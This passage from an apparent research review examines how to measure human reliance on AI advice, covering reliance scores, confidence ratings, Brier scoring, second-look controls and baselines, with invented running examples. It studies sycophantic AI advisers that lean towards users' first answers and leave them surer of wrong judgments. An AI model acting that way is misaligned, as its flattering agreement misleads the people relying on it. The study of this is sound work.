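This calculation compares people's final accuracy with the AI's accuracy instead of with that of their own first judgments. It starts from the AI's accuracy, adds the share of cases where people override wrong advice, and subtracts the share where they override right advice. The result is 75 + 10.5 − 12 = 73.5% for A and 67 + 2.1 − 4 = 65.1% for B. People lose nearly the same amount with each AI, 1.5 points with A and 1.9 with B, and the harm from B's agreeableness appears as lower AI accuracy. The 67% fairly describes the advice people received, but B wouldn't score 67% working alone, because it would give different answers without a first judgment to lean towards.

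### Checking the formula against the hotel reviews

The hotel review experiment allows a check because its AI was right on exactly half of each person's 16 reviews. If the AI's errors were unrelated to people's errors, it would have corrected half of the wrong first judgments and contradicted half of the right ones. Under that assumption, the published RAIR, RSR and accuracy of first judgments give a prediction for each group.

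| Group | Correction rate | Error-introduction rate | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 14.8% | 14.1% | −1.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 19.5% | 15.3% | +0.7 points | +2.5 points |

The formula gets the direction right in both groups but predicts less than a third of the gain from highlighting. The assumption that the errors were unrelated does not explain the mismatch. To produce the observed results, the AI would have had to correct 94% of people's wrong judgments in the group with highlighting and almost none in the other group. Neither is plausible for an AI that was right half the time.

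Two explanations remain. The published ratios are probably per-person averages, which need not match the pooled ratios. People may also have changed some answers after the AI confirmed them. The missing 1.7 points amount to about 27 of the group's 1,584 decisions, so a small number of people spotting their own mistakes would be enough to explain the gap. A small table with the counts for all eight patterns would settle the question.

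### Using changes in confidence

Campagner and colleagues try to capture how confirmations influence people who keep their answer. Their measure, the *appropriate reliance level*, uses confidence ratings from before and after the advice:

appropriate reliance level = (011 + 101 + 001 + 111 with higher confidence + 000 with lower confidence) / all

Accepted corrections, resisted errors and self-corrections always count as successes. When the person and the AI agree throughout, the case counts only if the person's confidence rose when both were right or fell when both were wrong. The patterns 010, 100 and 110 never count. A footnote in the paper prints 011 twice where the text implies 001, but Cabitza and colleagues print the formula correctly.

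A second measure, *appropriate influence*, adjusts the score for chance. It is 1 − (1 − observed level) / (1 − level expected by chance). A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance. The chance level assumes that the person's decisions are independent of the AI's and that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall.

Campagner and colleagues applied these measures to their four medical studies. They give the total as 330 clinicians, but the numbers in their study descriptions add up to 314. Cabitza and colleagues scored the same studies with the same formula.

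| | Knee MRI | Spine X-ray | Heart tracings | Endoscopy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 12 | 7 | 21 | 274 | 314 |
| Accuracy of the AI | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% | |
| Final decisions matching the AI | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Error rate in agreement | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Appropriate reliance level | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.59 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
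| Appropriate reliance level in *Calibrating Reliance* | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.26 to 0.35 | 0.28 |

Campagner and colleagues conclude that clinicians relied on the AI appropriately in only about half of cases. They attribute the especially low score for knee scans to radiologists too often ignoring correct advice, and they suggest an information campaign about what the technology can do.

The published figures are enough to check this explanation. In the MRI study, 71% of final decisions matched the AI's and 9% of those matches were wrong, so the radiologist's final decision and the AI's were both right about 65% of the time. Accepted corrections account for 3 points of that. In the remaining 62% or so, the radiologist was right from the start and the AI agreed. Final accuracy was about 80%, so in another 15% of decisions the radiologist was right and the AI was wrong.

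Accepted corrections and right answers given despite wrong advice therefore contribute about 0.18 to the score. The total score was 0.28, so the confidence ratings contributed about 0.10. This means at least half of all decisions in the study were right diagnoses that the AI confirmed but that counted as failures because the radiologist didn't become more confident.

The radiologists rejected most corrections, which lowered their accuracy by about 15 points, but their unchanged confidence explains much more of the low score. An information campaign might help with the rejected corrections, but there seems to be little reason to try to change the radiologists' confidence.

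### Two scores for the same heart tracings

The two papers report similar scores for the MRI study but very different ones for the heart tracings, 0.52 in one and 0.17 in the other. On Cabitza and colleagues' grading scale for these scores, the same 21 clinicians would be graded "very good" (0.5 to 0.6) by the first score and "insufficient" (below 0.2) by the second.

Missing confidence ratings probably explain the gap. The description of the heart study mentions no confidence question, and Cabitza and colleagues' analysis of confidence covers only five of their six diagnostic tasks. In an outcome table reconstructed as for the MRI study, counting only accepted corrections and right answers given despite wrong advice as successes gives about 0.18. That is almost exactly the lower score, so apparently no confirmation counted as a success. Counting half of the confirmations as well gives about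 0.52, the higher score.

The endoscopy result in the journal article fits the same pattern. Counting half the confirmations gives about 0.53, close to the published 0.51. Campagner and colleagues write that only the MRI and X-ray studies measured confidence, although their description of the endoscopy study includes ratings on a four-point scale. If they filled in the missing ratings this way, the overall score of 0.51 depends largely on an assumption, since endoscopy supplies about 12,000 of the roughly 14,000 decisions.

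A published score should come with the shares of confirmations after which confidence rose, fell or stayed the same. Readers could then see how much of the score comes from decisions and how much from confidence ratings.

### What the confidence rule rewards

The running example shows how much the score depends on the ratings. Every row below uses the same decisions, so final accuracy is always 73.5% with A and 65.1% with B.

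| What happens to confidence after a confirmation | Advisor A | Advisor B |
|---|---|---|
| It never changes | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| It rises half the time and falls half the time | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| It always rises | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| It rises when the person is right and falls when they are wrong | 0.84 | 0.95 |

If confidence always rises, the score equals final accuracy. In the last row, B scores higher than A, although it leaves people with 84 more wrong decisions. All 300 errors that B confirmed count as successes because the people who made them became less sure.

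Becoming less sure of a wrong answer has some value, because a doctor with doubts may order another test or ask a colleague. But the recorded decision is still wrong, and the score counts the drop in confidence as equal to a correction. If doubts matter because they lead to further checks, recording the checks would be better.

People who are already certain face the opposite problem. Someone who is right, gives the highest confidence rating, and then hears the AI agree cannot give a higher one, so the case counts as a failure. How likely this is depends on the scale, which had six points in the MRI and X-ray studies and four in the endoscopy study. Unchanged confidence counts as a failure at any point on the scale, and most small changes won't show up on a short one.

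The correction for chance makes this worse because it assumes that confidence always changes. Working backwards from the published scores gives chance levels between 0.50 and 0.56. People who sensibly leave their rating unchanged when nothing surprising has happened will therefore seem to do worse than chance. The negative values in the medical studies may reflect rating habits more than how clinicians treat advice.

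In the X-ray study, Campagner and colleagues divided seven orthopaedists into a more confident and a less confident group. After seeing the advice, the more confident group's odds of a right diagnosis almost tripled, while the less confident group became slightly less accurate. Yet the less confident group had the higher appropriate reliance level (0.53 against 0.43). Seven people provide little evidence about orthopaedists in general, but the result shows that the score can be higher for a group whose accuracy fell after seeing the advice than for one whose accuracy rose.

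In the MRI study, the less confident radiologists scored 0.50 with plain advice and the more confident ones scored 0.27. If confident people had less room to move up the scale, that could explain only part of the gap, because the less confident group also scored 0.27 on scans where the AI's advice came with a heat map.

A deeper problem with judging confidence case by case is that the person can't tell a false confirmation from a true one. It would be reasonable for people to become more confident after every confirmation from Advisor A, but under the rule this would count as a success in 450 cases and a failure in 100.

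### The measure in an experiment on AI confidence

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, used the appropriate reliance level to study how an AI's stated confidence affects people. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. A simulated AI was right on ten and described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident. On eight puzzles its confidence was *calibrated*, meaning high when it was right and low when it was wrong. On seven its confidence was low when it was right and high when it was wrong, and on the other five it was moderate.

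Accuracy rose by 20 points on the puzzles with calibrated confidence, where the appropriate reliance level was 0.47, and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated confidence, where it was 0.25. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so each kind of confidence was always paired with particular puzzles, and some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

Here the score is consistent with accuracy, so it does no harm, but it is unclear what it adds. It also credits cases that aren't confirmations. In a pilot, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, both would be wrong at first in about 37% of cases. With four wrong options, the person and the AI would often pick different ones. A person who then kept their answer and felt less sure would count as a success under 000, although the AI had disagreed with them.

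Fregosi and colleagues say in a footnote that they weight cases of agreement by the change in confidence, but their printed formula has no weights. Weighting would at least distinguish a small drop in confidence from a large one, though it would still give no credit to someone who was already certain and right.

### Grading confidence with the Brier score

A graded score avoids most of these problems. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability a person gives to their answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Researchers would have to ask for confidence as a percentage, because a rating such as 4 out of 6 is not a probability.

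The doctor in the invented trial record mistook gout for a skin infection. Before the advice, the doctor was 60% sure, which gives a score of 0.36. After the AI agreed, the doctor was 85% sure, and the score worsened to 0.72. If the doctor's confidence had dropped to 50% instead, the score would have been 0.25, which is better but still far from good. A doctor who was 100% sure of a correct diagnosis would score 0 before and after the advice, with no penalty for being unable to become more confident.

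The Brier score also shows a drawback of agreement that accuracy does not measure. If people in the running example are 60% sure of every first judgment, which matches how often they are right, their average score before any advice is 0.240. If their confidence after the advice also matches how often they are right, both when the AI agrees and when it disagrees, their average score improves to 0.186 with A and 0.227 with B.

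Suppose B's users don't know that it leans towards their answer, and they treat its confirmations as if they were as informative as A's. They become 82% sure when they are right only 66% of the time. Their average score is 0.250, slightly worse than before they saw any advice. Although B has raised their accuracy by 5.1 points, they have a poorer sense of when they are right. This matters to anyone who uses the users' confidence to decide which cases to review.

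When a question has several options, a probability for the chosen answer alone isn't enough to score a judgment. Someone who picked an absurd answer and gave it a 0% chance of being correct would earn a perfect score, because that estimate would be accurate. Researchers can prevent this by asking for a probability for every option and adding up the squared differences between those probabilities and the outcomes (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). This is practical with three possible diagnoses, but with twenty it becomes tedious, and it is simpler to report accuracy and confidence separately.

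## Testing whether a confirmation kept a wrong judgment in place

Advisor B confirms 300 wrong first judgments, and all 300 end as wrong final decisions. How many of those errors B's advice caused depends on what people would have decided without it.

A *second-look control* is a condition in which people reconsider their first judgment without AI advice. The *retention effect* is the extra share of wrong first judgments that people keep after a false confirmation, compared with a second look without AI:

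retention effect = share of errors kept after a false confirmation − share kept after a second look

Suppose people who reconsider alone correct 25% of their errors. They would then have corrected 75 of the 300 errors that B confirmed. In the running example nobody revises an answer after a confirmation, so people keep 100% of these errors instead of 75%, a retention effect of 25 points. The effect is also 25 points with Advisor A, but A confirms only 100 errors, so its agreement prevents 25 corrections. If people still corrected 10% of their errors after B agreed, the effect would shrink to 15 points, or 45 decisions. It could be negative if people distrusted an AI so much that its agreement made them doubt themselves.

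### How often people correct themselves

The 25% is an invented round figure, and studies of medical diagnosis suggest it is too high. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave 186 students four written cases. One group gave only a first impression. The others also listed the evidence for and against their diagnosis, thought of two or six alternatives, and then gave a final answer. They changed 70 diagnoses (17%), 30 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. About 47% of their first diagnoses were right, so they corrected roughly 14% of their wrong answers and changed roughly 21% of their right answers to wrong ones.

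Mamede, Hautz, Berendonk and colleagues (2020), in *Think Twice*, asked physicians to return to difficult cases they had already diagnosed. Among those who received no instructions for the second look, accuracy rose from 21% to 23%, a net gain equal to about one in 40 of their initial errors. They may have corrected more errors than that while changing some right answers to wrong ones. Physicians who had to search for evidence for their diagnosis, against it, or both gained four to seven percentage points, but final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

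The rate at which people correct their own errors limits how many errors an AI's agreement can keep in place. At the rate in the student study, B's retention effect would be at most 14 points, or 42 decisions. Where people almost never catch their own mistakes, nearly all the harm from an agreeable AI comes from its failure to correct them.

People probably catch their own arithmetic slips far more often than their misconceptions, so researchers have to measure the rate of unaided correction on their own task. People in the control group should see the case again for about as long as the other participants spend on the advice. If they can click straight past the second screen, they will correct almost nothing, and a false confirmation will look harmless by comparison. Everyone should also get the same neutral prompt, such as "You can now keep or change your answer", because "Are you sure?"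 hints at a mistake.

Letting people choose whether to review their judgments is closer to ordinary work, where nobody makes a doctor reopen a case. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, 47 medical residents diagnosed 16 cases and could then reflect on each diagnosis and revise it. The paper concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that "Taking a Second Look is Not Enough".

### Why contradicted errors make a poor comparison

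Most studies have no second-look control, but many have enough data to compare the errors an AI confirmed with the errors it contradicted. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) gives counts for all eight outcome patterns from a study in which 109 clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians kept 131 of 150 errors (87%) when the AI had made the same mistake, and 160 of 359 (45%) when it contradicted them. This 43-point gap does not by itself show how much harm false confirmation did.

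Part of the gap in correction rates between contradicted and confirmed errors comes from contradictions helping people correct their errors. When a question has two possible answers, an AI that contradicts a wrong answer gives the right one. In the running example, people correct 60% of their errors after a contradiction, 25% after a second look alone and none after a confirmation. The gap is therefore 60 percentage points, but only 25 of them are the retention effect.

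The two sets of cases also differ in difficulty, because an AI tends to be wrong on cases that people find hard. The clinicians' first diagnoses were right in 853 of the 1,212 cases that the AI got right (70%) and in 146 of the 296 that it got wrong (49%). Their errors and the AI's were clearly correlated, although Wies and colleagues write that the clinicians' correctness and the AI's were independent because the clinicians made their first diagnoses without advice. Diagnosing first kept the AI from influencing those diagnoses, but both were judging the same lesions.

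The overlap between people's errors and an AI's varies. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people working without an AI were right about 62% of the time. They were right only 30% of the time on one group of cases that the AI got wrong, but did as well as usual on another.

This is also why the second-look control has to cover the same kinds of errors as the AI confirms. Suppose that half of the 400 wrong first judgments in the running example are slips, of which people correct 40% on their own, and half are misconceptions, of which they correct 10%, so the average is still 25%. Advisor A doesn't know what the person answered, so it may confirm few slips and many misconceptions. If all 100 of its false confirmations were misconceptions, people would have corrected 10 of them without A. The average rate would predict 25 corrections and overstate A's retention effect two and a half times.

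Real people also revise some answers after the AI agrees with them. In the melanoma study, clinicians corrected 19 of the 150 errors that the AI shared (13%) and changed 58 of the 853 right diagnoses that it shared to wrong ones (7%). They made their diagnoses with and without the AI at least two weeks apart, so some of these changes may come from reading the same image twice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians changed 33 right diagnoses to wrong ones although the AI agreed with them. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners corrected five wrong decisions after wrong advice.

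In the melanoma data, the AI's agreement kept errors in place only if the same clinicians would have corrected more than 13% of those errors on a second reading without the AI. The published counts don't include such a reading, so the retention effect could be large, zero or negative.

### Letting chance decide what people see

Random assignment solves both problems. After each first judgment, a computer picks one of three conditions at random: advice that repeats the person's answer, advice that contradicts it, or no advice. On average, the errors that receive a confirmation are then as hard to correct as the others. Analysts can restrict the comparison to wrong first judgments without biasing it, because people made those judgments before the random draw.

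| Comparison among wrong first judgments | Running example | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected after a second look, minus corrected after a confirmation | 25% − 0% = 25 points | Retention effect |
| Corrected after a contradiction, minus corrected after a second look | 60% − 25% = 35 points | Benefit of a correction |
| Corrected after a contradiction, minus corrected after a confirmation | 60% − 0% = 60 points | Both together |

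Researchers should make the same comparisons for first judgments that were right. The students who reconsidered their diagnoses changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and an AI that agreed with their first answers might have prevented some of the new errors.

Scripted advice confirms errors at random, whereas a real AI confirms errors that it is also prone to make or that the user has talked it into. To measure the effect of a real AI's agreement, researchers can have the AI produce advice on every case and randomly show or hide it. Among the wrong first judgments that the AI confirmed, they then compare the share people corrected when the advice was shown with the share they corrected when it was hidden. If the AI gives informed advice, it has to receive the first judgment in both conditions. This design suits hospitals better than scripted advice because nobody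 has to write false agreement about a patient.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* used part of this design in a trial with simulated patients. Some physicians saw an AI's suggested diagnosis during the consultation, while for others the AI ran in the background with its suggestions hidden. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for those who did not see it. At the 40% rate, physicians would probably have made about 21 of the 29 shared errors without seeing the suggestion. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The physicians also recorded no diagnosis before the suggestion appeared, so even a clear difference would not have separated errors that the AI kept in place from errors that it introduced.

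The same limit applies to *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, in which radiologists read chest X-rays both without an AI and with wrong AI results. They missed 2.7% of abnormalities without the AI and 20.7% to 33.0% when it wrongly reported nothing abnormal. False alarms rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0% when it wrongly reported an abnormality. Most of the extra misses must be new errors rather than existing ones that the AI confirmed, because the radiologists missed so few abnormalities without it.

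The number of decisions a trial needs depends heavily on how often people correct themselves. If they correct 25% of their errors on their own and 5% after a confirmation, about 50 wrong first judgments in each condition give the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they correct 10% on their own and 5% after a confirmation, the trial needs about 430. When 40% of first judgments are wrong, getting 430 wrong ones takes more than 1,000 decisions in each condition, and more if the same people and cases recur.

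### How close existing studies come

To estimate a retention effect, a study must randomly assign confirmations (or randomly show or hide advice), include a second look without AI, and mark answers as right or wrong. Each of these six studies lacks at least one of the three features.

| Study | Confirmation assigned at random | Second look without AI | Answers marked right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
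| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Jones and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Batista and Griffiths | Yes, through the type of chatbot | No | Yes |
| Rosbach and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Gor and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Wies and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

The study by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues comes closest in design. A coin flip decided which of each participant's cases received a confirmation and which a contradiction, so harder cases were no more likely to be confirmed than contradicted. Participants revised 1.2% of their diagnoses after a confirmation and 45.7% after a contradiction, and this gap must therefore be due to the advice. But if people reconsidering alone would also have changed about 1% of their diagnoses, the confirmations had no effect and the whole gap came from the contradictions.

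Answering that question requires only one more condition, in which people reconsider each case without advice. Existing data could provide a rough answer key for marking the judgments. Each case describes the symptoms that a public dataset lists for one disease, and that disease is one of the three options. The key would be rough because the researchers, who are not doctors, did not have the cases checked clinically. They have published the data for every trial.

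Jones and colleagues deliberately collected false confirmations but did not report on them separately. From each participant's first answers, they picked the two correct and two wrong answers the person had been most confident in. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer in one group, agreeing with both of the person's errors, and always argued for the right answer in another, correcting both. The first experiment therefore had about 74 false confirmations in a group of 37 people and 84 corrections in a group of 42.

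The published graphs cover only conversations where the assistant disagreed with the person, so they leave out the false confirmations. The data are public, so somebody could count how many people gave up their wrong answer in each group. People were randomly assigned to an assistant, so the comparison would be fair, but it would still compare confirmation with contradiction.

### When the AI's own errors supply the confirmations

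In the pathology study, the AI's estimates of the percentage of tumour cells came from a real model, including its mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues treated each expert's final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. When the AI's estimate was wrong in the same direction as the expert's and within 15 points of it, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's had 0.25. When the two estimates were more than 15 points apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The researchers conclude that the experts gave more weight to advice that agreed with their own flawed judgment.

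The analysis has a serious problem because it includes only cases in which the expert's final estimate was more than five points off. It therefore excludes experts who started out wrong, received a false confirmation and then corrected the error, and a test of retention has to count them. The experts also made no second estimate without the AI after the two weeks, so the study can't show how far their estimates would have moved anyway. And when the two earlier estimates are nearly the same, a regression has little information about how much weight to give each.

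Gor and colleagues report that teams kept their own wrong answer 64.5% of the time when one AI teammate repeated their mistake and the other AI's output contained the right answer. That was 20 of only 31 cases. In the 967 cases where the right answer was available and neither AI had repeated the team's mistake, teams failed to switch 2.0% of the time. So 3% of the opportunities to switch account for about half of all the failures.

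The number therefore measures how often one AI's agreement outweighed another AI's correction. It doesn't measure what happens when a team gets only a false confirmation and the right answer isn't on the screen.

The 2.0% rate also makes the gap look larger, because in most of those 967 cases the team was unsure of its first answer, and some teams presumably had no first answer to keep. Confident teams kept a wrong answer in 81.0% of 21 cases when an AI repeated it and in 8.3% of 157 cases when neither AI did. Unsure teams kept it in 30.0% of 10 cases and 0.7% of 810. If the larger set had the same mix of confident and unsure teams as the 31 cases, its rate would be about 6%, so confidence explains only a little of the gap. The errors that people and AIs share are tempting, which may explain a good deal more. With only 31 cases, the true rate at which teams keep a wrong answer that an AI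 repeated could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 79%.

### Why agreement makes people surer without making them more accurate

Before chatbots were in wide use, psychologists had found that agreement raises confidence. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues summarise several of these studies. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) described a *spurious consensus*, in which opinions agree but aren't independent. People are confident in such a consensus and discount independent opinions that conflict with it, so their confidence no longer matches their accuracy. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found that advice close to a person's numerical estimate raises confidence even when it barely changes the estimate, and that this gain disappears as the advice gets further from the estimate. In an experiment by Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020), people could adjust a bet on their answer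 after seeing a partner's answer. Agreement raised their bets more than disagreement lowered them.

An AI that has seen the user's answer and leans towards it produces a spurious consensus of two. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this can mislead even a perfectly logical person. Suppose someone has seen some evidence d₀ and believes each possible rule h with probability p(h | d₀). They pick a guess h* in proportion to those probabilities and tell the chatbot. A neutral chatbot would reply with an example d₁ generated by the true rule, but a sycophantic one generates an example that fits the guess. The person doesn't know this and updates in the normal way, using Bayes' rule:

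p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The updated belief, averaged over every guess people might make and every example they might then receive, is p(h | d₀), the same as before. As a group, people get no closer to the truth. But each person keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess and becomes nearly certain of it. If 20% of people start with the right rule, 20% still have it at the end, and the other 80% are just as sure of a wrong one.

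Their experiment with the 2-4-6 puzzle tested this by randomly assigning people to one of five chatbots. Over three rounds, people stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The results for four of the groups are below.

| What the chatbot offered | Found the rule | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples chosen to conflict with the person's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
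| Examples chosen to fit the person's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 produced without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Among people who never found the rule, confidence ratings rose by 10.5 points with examples that fitted their guess and fell by 15.8 points with examples that conflicted with it. This is strong evidence on confidence, but the evidence on accuracy is weaker because the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

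The experiment had no group that simply thought again, so we can't tell whether the fitting examples hindered people or the random ones helped them. Random examples carry information about the rule, so they must account for some of the difference. More people also dropped out of the random-number group, where 16.1% gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting examples. Even if all the missing people had failed to find the rule, about 25% of the random-number group would have found it, four times the share among people who used the ordinary chatbot.

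An uneven change in confidence is not in itself a sign of bias. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as they gain after a confirmation, and they read the much larger rise in their own data as confirmation bias. But suppose someone choosing between three diagnoses is 50% sure of one and gives the others 25% each. They consult an AI that is right 75% of the time and whose errors are split evenly between the wrong options. If the AI agrees, the person should become 86% sure. If it names another diagnosis, the person should switch to that one and be 67% sure of it. This person's confidence rises by 36 points after a confirmation and by 17 after a contradiction, without any bias.

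The participants behaved a little like this. Those who switched to the AI's diagnosis were slightly surer of it than they had been of their own (up 0.24), while those who kept their own diagnosis became less sure of it (down 0.36). To show bias, a researcher would have to tell participants how accurate the AI is and compare their confidence ratings with the ratings that this accuracy would justify.

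Extra confidence matters mainly because it can stop people from checking their judgments. In *More Isn't Always Better*, which gave people advice from a panel of AIs, confidence rose on all three tasks when the panel was unanimous and fell when it was divided. On two of the tasks, people in the unanimous condition had also been more confident before they saw any advice, so the AIs may have agreed more often on cases that looked easy. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing invented AI findings. When the findings were wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and confidence rose by 5.7. A doctor who has become more confident in a wrong diagnosis sees less reason to order a test that would reveal the mistake.

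### Less time and less checking

People may also keep an error because they stop looking for a better answer once the advice agrees with them. In the experiment with spoken advice, participants took 2.7 seconds on average to give their final answer after a confirmation and 6.0 seconds after a contradiction. A few very long pauses inflate these averages, and the estimates from a model that allows for them are 2.6 and 4.7 seconds. A second-look control would have shown how long people take without advice, and so whether confirmations sped them up or contradictions slowed them down.

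Eye tracking is a better measure of checking than time, which is crude. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, medical residents read cases with a suggested diagnosis that was sometimes wrong. Residents who overturned a wrong suggestion spent longer looking at the findings that pointed to the right diagnosis. Those who ended up with a wrong diagnosis showed no such increase, so their eye movements looked much like those in an ordinary case. Where eye tracking is impractical, software can log whether people reopen the image, scroll back through the notes or order another test.

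Time pressure offers another way to test this explanation. If a confirmation works by removing the reason to check, it should matter less when nobody has time to check. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathology experts a ten-second countdown on half of the images. With the countdown, the experts moved 55% of the distance towards the AI's estimates overall, compared with 49% without it. The link between how close the AI's estimate was to their own and how closely they followed it weakened, with the coefficient falling from 0.65 to 0.56. The drop is in the predicted direction, but the researchers report no test of whether the two coefficients differ, and a drop of that size could easily be noise.

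Comparing people who checked with people who didn't brings back the problem of unequal cases, because someone who reopens an image may already have had doubts. It is safer to compare how often people check in the three randomly assigned conditions, after a confirmation, after a contradiction and after no advice. If they check less after a confirmation than after no advice, the AI's agreement caused the difference. Correction rates in the same conditions only partly show whether the missing checks would have caught the errors, because the AI's agreement could also persuade people who check just as carefully as before to keep a wrong judgment.

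## Estimating the net value of AI advice against deciding without it

The *net decision value* of an AI is the average payoff of decisions people make with it minus the average payoff of the same decisions made without it. If a right decision is worth one point and a wrong one nothing, this is the difference in accuracy. It includes all the AI's effects on those decisions, including errors it corrects, errors it introduces and errors people keep because it agrees with them.

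Nobody can make the same decision both with and without the AI, so researchers have to choose a baseline to represent the decision without it. In the running example, that choice determines whether Advisor B looks useful or harmful.

### Choosing the baseline

Final accuracy is 73.5% with Advisor A and 65.1% with Advisor B. The table compares these figures with several baselines and relies on two new invented assumptions. The first is that people using their usual tools are right 70% of the time. The second is that B would be right 75% of the time, like A, if it had no first judgment to lean towards.

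| Baseline | Question it answers | Baseline accuracy | Gain with A | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judgment | How much did answers improve from first to last? | 60% | +13.5 | +5.1 |
| Second look, correcting 25% of errors | What did the advice add to thinking again? | 68.8% | +4.7 | −3.7 |
| Second look, correcting 10% of errors | The same | 62.8% | +10.7 | +2.3 |
| Separate group with its usual tools | Should the organisation introduce the AI? | 70% | +3.5 | −4.9 |
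| Better of person alone and AI alone | Does combining them beat using only one? | 75% | −1.5 | −9.9 |

First judgments are the easiest baseline to use because researchers already have them. But researchers who compare final answers with first judgments attribute every improvement to the AI, including corrections people would have made on their own.

The second-look control measures how much people improve by reconsidering without advice, so that the advice isn't credited with that gain. Suppose people who reconsider alone correct 25% of their errors and spoil 2% of their right answers. Over 1,000 decisions, they gain 100 right answers and lose 12, which raises their accuracy from 60% to 68.8%. A is still better than reconsidering alone, but B is worse. If people correct only 10% of their errors alone, B is slightly better than reconsidering. B breaks even when people can correct just under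 16% of their errors alone, and A when they can correct about 37%.

Reconsidering can also make people less accurate. In a study by Lambe and colleagues, medical students corrected about 14% of their wrong answers and changed about 21% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, accuracy would fall from 60% to 53%. B would then seem to add 12.1 points, but 7 of them would come from comparing it with a procedure nobody would adopt. When reconsidering lowers accuracy, the first judgment is the fairer baseline.

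A separate group working with its usual tools can search the web, open a textbook or ask a colleague, and its members don't have to give a first judgment. That makes it the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy the AI, but it requires a large sample. An 80% chance of detecting even the 4.7-point gain over a second look requires about 1,450 independent decisions in each condition, and A's 3.5-point gain over the usual tools would require more.

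The hardest baseline to beat is the better of the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) reports that, on average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than this baseline. Whether the combination looks successful therefore depends on the baseline chosen. However, AI alone may not be an option where the law or professional rules require a person to decide.

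### Using the same AI without showing its advice

An AI can also contribute without advising anyone. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this using ten existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes.

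In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI disagreed with them, people who saw the advice switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, though they kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. A second person who hadn't seen the advice sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. Because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, the extra corrections outweighed the extra mistakes.

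In the running example, the procedure would do slightly worse than advice if the second person were also right 60% of the time and made unrelated errors. That person would agree with 180 of A's 300 corrections, as many as people accept now, but would reject only 90 of its 150 wrong contradictions instead of 105. Accuracy would be 72% instead of 73.5%. But if A's users behaved like the people in the ten datasets, their accuracy would be only 67.2%, and the procedure would be clearly better.

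The procedure takes a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in 45% with Advisor A. It also accepts every false confirmation without review, including the 100 that A produces. The AI must give its advice without seeing the first person's answer, since an AI that leans towards that answer would rarely trigger a second opinion.

It did worst where people had little skill at the task. In a hotel review experiment where people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, it did worse than advice with explanations in three conditions.

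### Putting a price on errors and time

Accuracy weights all errors equally, but missing a disease usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary test. Suppose each of the 1,000 decisions is about whether a patient has a disease, and the errors divide as follows.

| | Missed cases | False alarms | All errors | Total cost if a miss costs 5 and a false alarm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second look without AI | 92 | 220 | 312 | 680 |
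| Advisor A | 115 | 150 | 265 | 725 |

People make 47 fewer errors with A, but the errors they still make are more harmful. They raise 70 fewer false alarms but have 23 more misses, so A's advice is worth having only if a miss is less than about three times as harmful as a false alarm. Reporting this break-even ratio lets readers apply their own view of how harmful each error is. Researchers who instead choose a single ratio should do so before seeing the results.

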